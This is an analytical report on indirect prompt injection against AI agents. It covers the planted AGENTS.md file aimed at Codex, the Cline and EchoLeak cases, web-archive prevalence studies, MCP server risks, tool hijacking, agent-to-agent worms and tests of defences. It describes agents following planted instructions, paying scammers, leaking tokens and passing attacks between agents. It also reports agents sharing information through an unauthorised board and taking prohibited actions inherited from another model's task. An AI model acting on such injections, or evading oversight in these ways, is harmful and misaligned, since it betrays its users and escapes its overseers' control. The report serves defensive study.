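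Two other attacks exploited the popularity of AI agents without co-opting one. Both used ordinary malicious software that would have done the same damage inside any other program. A malicious npm package copied login tokens for OpenAI's Codex and sent them to an attacker for about a month, according to Feedbagel's *Malicious npm package "Codex" stole developer credentials for a month before detection*. In October 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. It sent details of the user's computer to an attacker and tried to give the attacker access to it. Cursor said that at most 5,000 users were affected, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026).

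The file aimed at Codex is a more direct example of a co-opted agent. On 22 October 2026 the security firm Forever Security reported that its product had stopped a customer's agent from installing a known malicious package, before any of the package's code ran. The agent was following project instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, which was in the computer's Downloads folder and looked like a long set of engineering guidelines.

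Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* shows that a website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without asking the visitor. The researchers reproduced the whole sequence on their own machine, which proves that the route works but not that this attacker used it. Codex ignores such a file unless the folder is trusted, but a user who has already run Codex in the Downloads folder has made that folder trusted.

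In the researchers' tests, Codex ran the program named in the file more than 90% of the time. Markovic (2026) adds in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that most of these tests used a harmless program that opened a calculator, and that the researchers ran the real package only once, on an isolated machine. The file first made Codex change settings for the whole computer, so the attacker's command would also run in later sessions on unrelated projects.

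The researchers then wrote a different file for Claude Code. It presented a change of settings as part of a company's internal network, and the change would have sent the user's login token to the attacker. Claude Code made the change about half the time. This rate can't be compared directly with Codex's, which was nearly twice as high, because the two files asked for different things and a criminal wrote the one used on Codex.

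Forever sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has an interest in making the danger look large. It says about half of its customers run an agent in the Downloads folder. Its customers are companies, and a company may count if only one employee does this, so the share of people who do it could be much lower. The firm also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents worked as designed. That seems too generous, since an agent could refuse to take instructions from a folder that websites can write to, or ask the user before following a new file there. By 2 November, neither company had publicly responded.

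### Harm, permissions and ordinary precautions

The victims differed, but in each case the agent read content that an outsider could influence and had permissions that let it do damage.

| Case | Known harm | Permission that mattered | Precaution that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | None | Reading company files and displaying outside images | Blocking the relay through Teams |
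| Comment and Control | None | Running commands on a machine with secret keys | Keeping keys away from jobs that read outsiders' text |
| Claude for Chrome | None | Acting in the user's logged-in accounts | Checking that a click came from the user |
| Friendly Fire | None | Running commands without approval | Testing unfamiliar code on an isolated machine |
| Cline | Unwanted software on users' machines | Running commands and writing to a shared cache | Removing command access, or separating the cache |
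| Grok and Bankrbot | $30,000 to $40,000 still in dispute | Posting from an account that controlled a wallet | A transfer limit or a second approval |
| Codex file | None known | Changing settings and installing packages | Blocking known malicious packages |

In the Cline and Grok cases, the agent's operators had not directly given it the dangerous permission. Cline's sorting agent couldn't publish anything, and Grok gained a wallet through another company's product. An operator who listed only the tools each agent was supposed to use would have missed both risks. The list also needs to include what other systems do with the agent's output, such as a cached file or a post on X.

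Ordinary security practice would very probably have prevented the Cline attack. Cline had several chances to do so:

- It could have denied the sorting agent the ability to run commands.
- It could have kept the shared cache out of jobs that held publishing credentials.
- It could have acted on Khan's report, which arrived 27 days before the hostile issue.
- It could have tested whether the exposed token still worked after replacing its credentials.

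Any of the first three measures would have blocked the attack through the sorting agent, and the fourth would have stopped the release even after the theft. None requires the model to be better at recognising prompt injections. Cline has since adopted most of these measures, and npm now accepts its releases only from an identified automatic job, which uses no long-lived token that could be stolen.

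Microsoft couldn't prevent EchoLeak by simply taking away Copilot's access to email or company files, because Copilot is useful for combining the two. It could instead block the route by which data left. Microsoft already had ordinary web security rules for this, but the attack got around them through one approved service. A stricter list of approved services would have stopped this leak. But the attacker's email would still have influenced Copilot's answer, so an attacker could have misled the employee without sending any data out.

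Requiring user approval would have interrupted several of the attacks, including Friendly Fire and the default version of the Claude for Chrome attack. But it protects less than it seems to, because the agents that Choi and colleagues tested repeated the attacker's false explanation when they asked for permission. It also wouldn't have helped with Cline's sorting agent, which ran automatically with no user watching.

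The Codex file shows the value and limits of conventional malware protection. Forever's product recognised the package because researchers had already exposed the campaign behind it. The campaign had gone unnoticed for about two years before that, and a list of known malicious packages would not have blocked it during that time. Operating systems ask the user before running a program from the internet, but they have no such rule for text files, because text files could do nothing by themselves until agents began to follow the instructions in them.

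## Measurements of prompt injection on the public web

To find out how often an ordinary agent might come across injected instructions, researchers search archives of the public web.

### Searching a web archive

These studies usually search Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Researchers list phrases that often appear in injections, such as a command to disregard earlier instructions, and use a program to find every page that contains one. They then have to work out which of those pages were written to influence an AI system.

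When Google ran a simple search for phrases typical of prompt injections, in a study published in April 2026, most of the matches were harmless. Many were research papers, blog posts and security articles that quoted injections to explain them. One example of such an article is *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. It discusses many real injections and opens with a note asking AI agents not to follow them. A phrase search could match both the quotations and the note, which is itself an instruction to agents.

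False positives far outnumber real detections because real injections are so rare. A filter that caught every real injection and wrongly flagged only one harmless page in 10,000 would still raise about 120,000 false alarms in an archive of 1.2 billion pages. If 10,000 pages in the archive contained real injections, they would make up only about 8% of the flagged pages.

Programming mistakes can also inflate a count. *The Substring Trap*, a student project, describes a keyword scanner that reported injections in 9.87% of 207,391 posts by AI agents. Correcting three lines of its matching rules reduced the figure to 1.48%.

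Google filtered its results in three stages. A program searched for known phrases, Google's Gemini model classified each suspicious passage by its intent and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people checked what remained.

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues also combined a phrase search with manual checking in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They found 27,860 candidates and confirmed 12,075 of them (43%).

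They call their count a lower bound. A search for known English phrases misses other languages, disguised wording and text inside images. A site can also avoid being counted by showing an injection only to AI agents and sending the archive's crawler an ordinary page.

### Eight pages in a million

The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, so the rate is

9,676 / 1,200 million ≈ 8.1 pages per million, or one page in 124,000

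The paper also gives larger totals of 15,387 injections, 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. These include additional examples the researchers found using Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, so dividing the totals by 1.2 billion would overstate the rate.

The 9,676 pages were on only 285 hosts, an average of 34 pages each. The overall rate of eight per million therefore overstates exposure for an agent that never visits those hosts and understates it for one that goes through a host page by page, which may encounter the same injected text dozens of times.

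A few site owners can also change the overall rate. If one owner removed an injection from 2,000 pages, the rate would fall from 8.1 to 6.4 per million, even if nothing else changed. For estimating a trend, the sample is therefore closer to 285 observations than to 9,676.

Many of the injections also shared the same wording. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections from all three sources into 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95% of the total. The most common template appeared on 2,722 pages. A filter that recognised those 54 templates would catch nearly everything in the collection, but that is partly because the researchers had searched for familiar phrases.

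### What the authors of the text wanted

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections from all three sources by aim. Some had more than one.

| Aim | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
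| Improving the reputation of a product, source or person | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | 10 |

Most of these injections weren't meant to turn an agent against its user. The largest group, 8,469 injections, contained instructions to produce corrupted output, such as random strings or endless repetition, which would mainly annoy a company collecting the site's text. Others were meant to stop AI developers from training on the page. Some job sites included instructions for AI systems to put a telltale phrase in any application they wrote, so that the employer could spot automated applicants.

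At most 1,691 injections, or 11%, were meant to improve a reputation, steal data or run a harmful command. Of these, 1,521 were meant to improve a reputation, including 542 demands to cite a particular source, all on two hosts. Attempts to steal data appeared on ten pages. Even if all ten came from Common Crawl, that would be less than one page in 100 million.

Khodayari and colleagues found that about 78% of injections were in a site's own content, 20% were in content hosted by a third-party platform, and only 1.4% came from user interactions. Few were therefore cases of the classic attack, in which a stranger adds hostile text to an innocent owner's page. But Common Crawl misses many of the places where strangers can write, including most social media.

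About 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor. Most were in data that browsers never display, such as headers (technical information that a server sends with a page). Others used tiny letters or text in the same color as the background.

### How long injections stay online

The researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. An injection was already present in 93% of the copies they could retrieve from three months earlier, 77% from six months earlier and 66% from a year earlier.

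Many of the injections were old, but these figures don't show how long a typical injection lasts, because a snapshot is much more likely to catch text that stays up for years than text that stays up for a day. A scam page that lasted a week would usually be missing from the sample. In January 2026, about three months after the snapshot, the researchers loaded pages that had contained injections in ordinary page elements, and roughly a third of those injections no longer appeared.

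### Whether the injections worked

Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different injections at random, with one page for each. They gave each page, in four formats, to 13 models and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 trials. They read each answer and found that the model had followed the injected text in 81 trials, about 1.6%.

The format made a large difference:

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
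|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The server's full response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

HTML code often shows that a passage is hidden, and converting a page to plain text removes that clue. But the low rates for the two longest formats are partly misleading, because many pages were too long for the model to process, and those failures don't show that it resisted an attack.

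Small models (up to 8 billion parameters) followed the injection in 4.2% of trials, and in 8% of trials when they received plain text. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed it in 0.6% of trials. In six trials, a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

The 1.6% success rate is low compared with many benchmark results, but researchers write benchmark attacks to succeed, and many of these web injections were protests or jokes. The trials also reused the same 100 injections, so a few effective ones could account for most of the 81 successes. A success could be as harmless as a summary in German. None of the models could take actions, so the experiment didn't test whether the same text would make an agent send money.

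As a rough illustration, an agent that read random pages from the archive and followed 1.6% of the injections would follow one about every eight million pages. In most of those cases, the injection's author would have wanted the agent to produce nonsense or treat the author's own content better. The true figure could be higher or lower, since real agents don't read random pages and the search missed an unknown number of injections.

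### Google's scan and the 32% rise

Google scanned several Common Crawl snapshots and gave examples of six kinds of injection. Four were mostly not dangerous: pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site in the last group tried to waste agents' resources by luring them to a page that streamed text forever. Google classed the other two kinds, data theft and destruction, as malicious.

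The malicious examples were crude. Some authors asked agents to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google considered unlikely to work. Others seemed to be running experiments. Google saw no significant number of advanced attacks, even though criminals could have copied the data-theft methods that security researchers published in 2025.

Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple the number in a year if it continued. Google gives no absolute counts, however. A rise from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance, but a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would be unlikely to be, unless most of the new cases came from a few sites. Common Crawl's snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. The figure is reasonable evidence that interest was growing, but it doesn't establish how fast.

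Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that refuse crawlers, so the scan left out most of LinkedIn, Facebook and X. Google said it would cover social media in a separate study but doesn't appear to have published one as of early December 2026. The gap matters most for agents that make trades based on social media posts.

### Counts from security vendors

Security vendors look for attacks that affect their customers, so they can find cases that a web archive misses. They also sell protection, which gives them a financial interest in finding that the threat is growing. Vendors use very different denominators for their figures, and some report figures without one.

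In July 2026, the network security vendor Zscaler described two campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In the first, scammers built a page that looked like documentation for a programming library. They hid text in it claiming that an agent had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error, payable by card or with about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. The scammers also had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites. In the second, a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained hidden instructions to recommend the fake site as the real one.

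Zscaler tested the payment page on an agent that had a payment tool and no spending limit, without using real money. The agent paid when it ran on 4 of 26 models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the 26 models classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate, each under different conditions, but none did when the agent also had the real site for comparison.

No agent is confirmed to have paid these scammers. SC Media reported that their cryptocurrency wallet had received some money, but not in the small amount the page requested. The page also showed human visitors the same ways to pay, so even a matching payment wouldn't prove that an agent had sent it. Zscaler doesn't say how many pages it examined, so its findings can't be turned into a rate. The "4 of 26" figure is a count of models, not of pages or attempts.

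Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) records a roughly fivefold rise in detections of long malicious prompts between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of everything the vendor observed in May. Detections of short malicious prompts stayed roughly level.

Check Point's rate of one per cent, or 10,000 per million, is more than 1,000 times the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found, but it is a share of prompts sent to AI systems that Check Point monitors rather than of web pages. A single prompt can include several web pages and documents, and some of the attacks may have come from users who pasted in a long text. Check Point argues that long prompts are more typical of indirect injection, which is plausible, but length doesn't identify the source of any particular prompt. A detection also means only that a filter flagged the prompt, not that an attack was confirmed. Some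 of the rise could be due to customers giving their agents more outside material to read, which would still increase exposure.

Other vendors' reports are collections of cases. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* says Forcepoint searched for known phrases, and Check Point says this kind of research has found ten confirmed cases aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing keys. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it, but knew of no confirmed success against a working review system. It also rates an attack's severity by the attacker's intent, so an attack rated "critical" may never work.

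### Why rare pages and serious incidents can coexist

A rate per million pages describes how often an agent would encounter prompt injection by chance, but an attacker can choose a target. The attack on Cline needed one hostile title where one agent would read it, and EchoLeak needed one email. Neither would have noticeably changed a count across 1.2 billion addresses.

Attackers can also bring agents to a page. The scammers Zscaler reported filled their page with search terms so that it would rank highly for people and agents looking for a particular programming library. An archive counts this as one page, the same as a page nobody visits, but it could reach most of the agents that search for that library. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection on the 10,000 most popular sites, so ordinary browsing should be less risky than average, but this doesn't protect an agent that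 follows a search result to an obscure site.

Web archives don't include many of the places where agents work, such as inboxes, company files and private code repositories. Even public code needs its own measurements, because a hostile comment may affect only an agent assigned to that project. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) studies hidden text for AI systems on GitHub and cites earlier work that reproduced eleven attacks on GitHub's automated workflows with agents from four AI providers.

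Injections can be much more common in a private channel where people have a motive to plant them than on the public web. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ. It found hidden text meant to influence AI screening in 2,030 of them, about 1%. The share rose sharply in 2024 and has since fallen slightly, but the number of CVs with hidden text kept growing because more people applied.

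More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instruction. Applicants had added invisible lists of skills or invented experience, which is closer to planting false facts than to prompt injection in the strict sense. If explicit instructions appeared in about 0.1% of CVs, the rate would be roughly 1,000 per million, more than 100 times the rate for web pages. The methods differed, since Zhang and colleagues looked for any hidden text and the web study looked for known phrases. Even so, a job applicant knows that software will probably read the CV and benefits directly if the hidden text works, whereas someone writing a random web page usually has no such target.

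Businesses have a similar motive. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) reports that Microsoft counted 31 companies that hid prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a visitor clicks one of these helpful-looking buttons, it sends the company's text to an assistant.

Phrase searches are worst at detecting false information. A search for injected instructions would miss a fabricated news report, and a person checking the page might not recognise the report as false. None of these web scans estimates how many such pages agents read.

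## How wider use of agents increases exposure

A hostile web page does no harm until an agent reads it, so the risk depends on how people use agents as well as on how well models resist injection. The expected number of successful attacks in a month is roughly

*N* × *m* × *h* × *p*

where *N* is the number of agents, *m* the number of outside items each agent reads, *h* the share of those items that are hostile, and *p* the chance that a hostile item works. Multiplying by the average loss from a successful attack gives the expected harm.

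Adding agents raises *N*. It probably raises *h* too, because attackers gain more from planting text when more agents will read it. Connecting an agent to another source raises *m*, but which sources an agent reads can matter more than how many. For example, hidden text aimed at AI was far more common in one recruitment company's CVs than on public web pages.

New tools and permissions mainly raise the loss. OpenAI argues that a customer support agent, human or AI, needs limits on what it can do because some customers will try to mislead it. Tools can also raise *p*, because stealing data takes one tool that can read the data and another that can send it out. An agent with three tools that read private data and two that send messages has six such pairs, and adding a third sending tool raises the number to nine.

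Longer unattended runs make a successful attack both more likely and more damaging. Suppose hostile items arrive at a steady rate and a person checks the agent only at the end of a run. Doubling the length of the run roughly doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, and also doubles the average time before anyone notices. The agent would therefore be expected to spend about four times as long under an attacker's control in an eight-hour run as in a four-hour run, and about twice as long as in two four-hour runs with a check in between.

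When agents read each other's output, *h* also depends on how many agents an attacker has already taken over, so one successful attack can lead to more.

### From one exposure to a thousand

Suppose a hostile item has a 0.1% chance of working, and a company's agents encounter 1,000 of them. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The expected number of successes is one. There would be none 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time.

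An agent is exposed when it encounters hostile text, not whenever it visits a page. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on one in 124,000 pages on the public web. At that rate, agents would have to read about 124 million random pages to encounter 1,000 injections, which would take about 340 agents reading 1,000 pages a day for a year. Most of those injections would be pranks or protests. An attacker who emails a company's agents directly could produce 1,000 exposures to a real attack in an afternoon.

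### Shared models and shared sources

The 63% figure depends on the agents failing independently of one another, which is unlikely if they run the same model with similar instructions.

At the opposite extreme, 1,000 identical agents read the same post, and one post in 1,000 works on their model. Either every agent fails or none does. The chance of any success is 0.1% instead of 63%, but a success co-opts all 1,000 agents, so the expected number of co-opted agents is still one. An attacker who writes about 700 different posts has an even chance of finding one that works on every agent.

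A record without failures is weak evidence of safety in this situation, because after 100 such posts there would be a 90% chance that nobody had seen one. Shared sources, such as a feed that many trading agents read, have a similar effect.

Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that spreads between agents on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the Cline attacker installed. Each trial allowed up to three attempts. With the model GLM-5, the attack succeeded on the first attempt in 48% of trials and within three attempts in 56%. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 86%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate rose from 54% to 78%, compared with the 90% that independence would predict. As with the repeated attacks on Opus 4.5, an attack that failed once was likely to fail again.

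### How agents connect to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), launched in November 2024, has become the usual way for agents to connect to outside tools. A shared format can cut the number of connectors needed between ten applications and 100 services from as many as 1,000 to 110, because each application and each service needs only one.

A service joins by running a small program called an MCP server. When an agent's software connects, the server sends a list of its tools, giving the name, a plain-language description and the required inputs for each. The software puts this list in the model's context. The model picks a tool, the server carries out the call, and the result goes back into the context. Whoever runs the server can therefore influence the model through the description as well as the result, and the model receives the description before the agent has used the tool.

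*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected the whole public MCP registry in August 2026, which listed 21,643 servers. A pattern-based scanner flagged serious weaknesses in 11.1% of the 14,353 servers whose source code was available. Kraishan checked 414 of the scanner's findings by hand and lowered the estimate to about 7.6%, or roughly 1,100 servers.

Changes after installation may matter more. Of the servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so silently. More worryingly, 4.2% kept their registry identity but redirected their connection to a different host, and the protocol doesn't notify software that has already installed them. Most of these changes are probably ordinary maintenance, but a user may end up running a different tool from the one they approved.

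*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) searched the open internet for MCP servers in July 2026. It detected more than 21,000, but confirmed only 640 as production servers and tested 414. Of those tested, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard method of controlling access. Some may have checked users in another way, so the share open to anyone may be lower. Within three days, 41.6% of the confirmed servers had disappeared, so such counts go out of date quickly.

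Counts of agents are harder to find than these counts of tools. OpenClaw's telemetry showed more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026, and Robinhood had more than 150,000 agent trading accounts by late September. Each figure comes from the developer of a single product, and neither estimates the total number of agents.

Zhang and colleagues also examined OpenClaw settings that people had published on GitHub. None of the 36 backup files or 14 active deployments were set to run the agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that discards changes afterwards. Even if those 50 were a fair sample, as many as about 6% of all OpenClaw setups could still use one, and people who publish their settings may be unusually careless. But 29 of the 36 backups included settings that controlled who could connect to the agent, so their owners had thought about security, though mostly about strangers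 logging in. This kind of attack doesn't require the attacker to log in.

### Tools that interfere with other tools

An agent with many tools relies on their descriptions to decide which to use and in what order. *Les Dissonances*, a paper by Li, Cui and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, studies how a malicious tool can exploit this.

The malicious tool offers a service that seems useful to another tool, such as preparing its input. The agent then calls the malicious tool just before or after the legitimate one. In one example from the research, a tool formatted search terms for a YouTube search, but it could also replace a search for a political candidate with one for a scandal about that candidate, while the search tool itself worked normally. A tool in this position can pollute another tool's results or harvest private information from the task.

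Li and colleagues automated the attack and tried it against 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents. The results were:

- at least 75% of the tools could have their place in the agent's workflow hijacked
- of those, 72% were open to data harvesting, or about 54% of all 66
- of those hijacked, 68% were open to polluted results, or about 51% of all 66

These figures are shares of legitimate tools that an attacker could exploit. They don't measure how many malicious tools exist, and the attack works only if the agent already has one. A developer could add a malicious tool without choosing it, because developers often import tools in bundles. Some tool descriptions can also load from the tool maker's server while the agent is running, so a check at installation could miss the attack.

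Each added tool therefore increases exposure in two ways. It might be malicious, and it gives any malicious tool already present another target.

### Spread from agent to agent

Two attacks in 2024 copied injections from agent to agent, following Greshake and colleagues' self-forwarding email of 2023. In Morris II, a hostile email made an assistant leak data and forward the text to other assistants. Prompt Infection worked similarly among agents in one team. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes both 2024 attacks as early worms, programs that spread without human help.

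Experiments in 2026 used more realistic systems. An attack by Zhang and colleagues wrote itself into an OpenClaw agent's startup instructions and then got the agent to pass it on in group chats. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each representing a person. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), Zha and Wang sent an attack between three different agent systems.

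The agents in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) belonged to different simulated users, who asked them to read and write ordinary shared files. The agents couldn't contact each other, but a hostile file put a false memory into one agent, which later copied the attack into a new file for another user's agent to read.

| Experiment | Agents involved | Spread | Speed | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
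| Zhang and colleagues | Chains of up to 5 hops | 3.0 to 4.8 hops on average, depending on the route | Projected, not measured | A sandbox |
| Microsoft Research | 6 | All 6 | Went round the group and kept circulating for over 12 minutes | Limits on the number of actions |
| Zha and Wang | Chains of 3 hops | All 3 hops | Depended on how often the agents woke up | Disabling messages |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | 30 | 60% to 100% of agents | About one new agent every two time steps | Too few agents reading infected files |

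According to the original report on Microsoft's test, the message spread through six agents on a platform that had more than 100. A later Microsoft page says it spread through more than 100 agents.

Epidemiologists describe how a disease spreads with a reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows when *R* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. For agents, *R* is roughly the number of new agents each co-opted agent reaches, multiplied by the chance that the attack works on each one.

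Zhang and colleagues measured an average success rate of 63% across five models and assumed five contacts per cycle, which gives an *R* of about 3.2. With the most compliant model, they projected that the attack would approach its peak among 40,000 agents in seven or eight cycles. I wouldn't rely on that projection, because it assumes that the agents all mix freely, which nobody has measured, and the researchers expect slower spread outside the laboratory.

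In the 30-agent experiment, where researchers did measure the spread, *R* was only 1.3 to 2.1 early on, and growth was roughly steady instead of exponential. Agents usually adopted the attack when they read an infected file, but most files they read were clean. About 53% of infected agents infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. One file directly infected 14 agents over 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory wouldn't end such an outbreak, because the assistant could pick up the attack again from a file still in circulation.

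That attack relied on an outside service, run by the attacker, that put a fresh copy of the text in each new file. Blocking uploads to unfamiliar services would weaken the attack, because the text would then lose detail each time an agent rewrote it. Zhang and colleagues found similar decay, with chains averaging 3.0 hops when agents had to repeat the text themselves, compared with 4.8 when they passed on an add-on package.

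Blocking the harmful action doesn't necessarily stop an attack from spreading between agents. When Zhang and colleagues restricted which commands OpenClaw could run, the attacker's commands failed, but agents kept passing the attack on at nearly the same rate. An operator who looked only for damage would have missed the spread.

False claims can spread between agents too. In another Microsoft test, the attacker got one agent to post a false accusation about a second agent, then prompted a few other agents to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence. Trading agents can affect each other without exchanging text. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out that a co-opted agent's sales can lower a price, which may lead other agents to sell.

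### Connections that nobody planned

Operators may not know which of their agents can influence each other. During OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which involved no outside attacker, agents on separate tasks shared information through an unauthorised message board. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that investigated the incident, counted roughly 1,200 participants.

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested two conditions for this kind of spread. They found that the default settings of one common testing tool let supposedly separate runs exchange data. They then gave agents the record of a half-finished task in which another model had begun a prohibited action. The agents took prohibited actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of inherited tasks. The rates for inherited tasks were 5 to 45 percentage points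 higher than when someone asked directly for the same harmful action.

The experiment suggests that testing agents one at a time can miss how they treat each other's work. This supports the argument by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. However, the experiment didn't show an outbreak, since the researchers supplied the unsafe record themselves.

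### Whether better models offset the growth

The main reason for optimism is that *p* is falling. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that, on the company's hardest test of direct injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. If the success rate of indirect attacks also fell to one sixth, the chance of at least one success in the earlier example would fall from 63% to 15%, but six times as many exposures would bring it back to 63%.

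Better resistance could have an even larger effect on worms. With five contacts per agent, a fall in the success rate from 63% to 15% would reduce *R* from about 3.2 to 0.75, so outbreaks would die out instead of growing. But with 20 contacts per agent, *R* would still be 3.

Attackers can improve as well. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, but *Share-Borne AI Virus* also used an AI agent to develop its attack. Producing a version that spread reliably with GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development jobs. The researchers stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. By then, the attack was spreading from the first assistant to another in about 20% of runs. Attacks on stronger models therefore seem to be more expensive but still possible.

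That expense is less of a deterrent when the finished attack can reach more agents. Suppose an attack costs $20,000 to develop, works 0.1% of the time and earns $50 per success. The attacker would need 400,000 exposures to break even, so the attack would be a poor investment against a few thousand agents but a good one against several million.

Criminals may also have easier ways to make money, such as using stolen passwords and ordinary malware. This would fit Google's finding that few injections on the web were advanced. These easier options are a reason to expect fewer attacks now, but that reason weakens as people give agents more money and access.

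Agents can help defenders too. Some models found most of the security flaws in their own code when researchers asked for a review, and agents could look for ordinary mistakes, such as excessive permissions, that make an injection more damaging. On Microsoft's platform, one agent wrote a popular post about privacy, and others later repeated its language while refusing attacks that had worked before. *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that self-spreading ideas did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about them. Warnings were less effective against Zhang and colleagues' attack, where the strongest written rules reduced the success rate from 65% to 37%.

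A model that resists injection in one setting may not resist it in another. Microsoft found Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly immune to injections in a simulated marketplace, while GPT-5 did poorly on the platform with many agents. Because these were different models, the comparison doesn't show that joining a network made either one more vulnerable to injection.

### Measuring risk per agent

The newest models from the leading developers have very probably become harder to co-opt each time they encounter an attack. But the risk per agent may not be falling, because each agent now reads more and can do more.

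Determining whether attacks are growing faster than use requires a count of attacks and a measure of use. Suppose confirmed cases rise from 20 to 40 a year while agents' working time rises from 1 million to 4 million hours. The number of cases has doubled, but the rate has halved from 20 to 10 per million hours. The registry and internet scans don't measure either number. Companies that run agents could publish both, along with the loss and the number of agents affected in each case, which would show how often a single failure affects several agents.

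Reported cases alone wouldn't show whether successful attacks were becoming more common, because better detection could also raise the count. Researchers could also run decoy agents, with worthless credentials and fake money, that read ordinary inboxes, code discussions and social media. If one group stayed unchanged for a year, a rise in its rate of successful attacks would show that attackers had become more active or more skilful. A second group, with the same sources and tools but regular model updates, would show how much newer models helped. A third could gain tools and connections at the same pace as real users' agents, and its rate would be the closest to the risk a typical agent faces.

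## Tests of defences

Defences can make an attack less likely to succeed or limit the damage when one does. Some change the model or the text it receives. Others change the software around the model, the agent's permissions, or which actions need a person's approval. The most useful tests run the same agent with and without a defence, and count both successful attacks and completed ordinary tasks.

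### Changing the model or its input

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source. They prepare examples in which the user's request and the outside text occupy separate marked slots, plant instructions in the outside text, and train the model to follow only the user's request. SecAlign, the modified Llama model that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested, was trained this way. Google trains Gemini on variations of attacks that its own testers and outside researchers have found. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that fewer attacks now succeed as a result, but gives no figures.

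A company that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it, but it can change the prompt. In "sandwiching", the software repeats the user's request after the outside text. In "spotlighting", it marks or encodes the outside text to show the model where that text begins and ends. Two teams tested both methods on AgentDojo while developing their own defences, and got very different results for spotlighting. In *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4o-mini, sandwiching cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to 14.7%, but spotlighting raised it to 35.2%. In *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4o, spotlighting cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 45.1% to 0.3%, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 85% to 62.5%. The teams used different models and may have marked the text differently, so an operator can't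 assume that either result will carry over to another agent.

A filter is a separate program that scans outside text first and blocks or removes anything that resembles an injected instruction. In Wen and colleagues' test, a filter called PIGuard cut the attack success rate to 0.9%, but the agent then completed only 43.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% without it. Office email is full of legitimate requests, and a filter with access only to the email can't determine which of them the user wants the agent to carry out. Attackers can also disguise their wording. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which altered spelling got past commercial filters up to 100% of the time, while the target model still followed the injected instructions.

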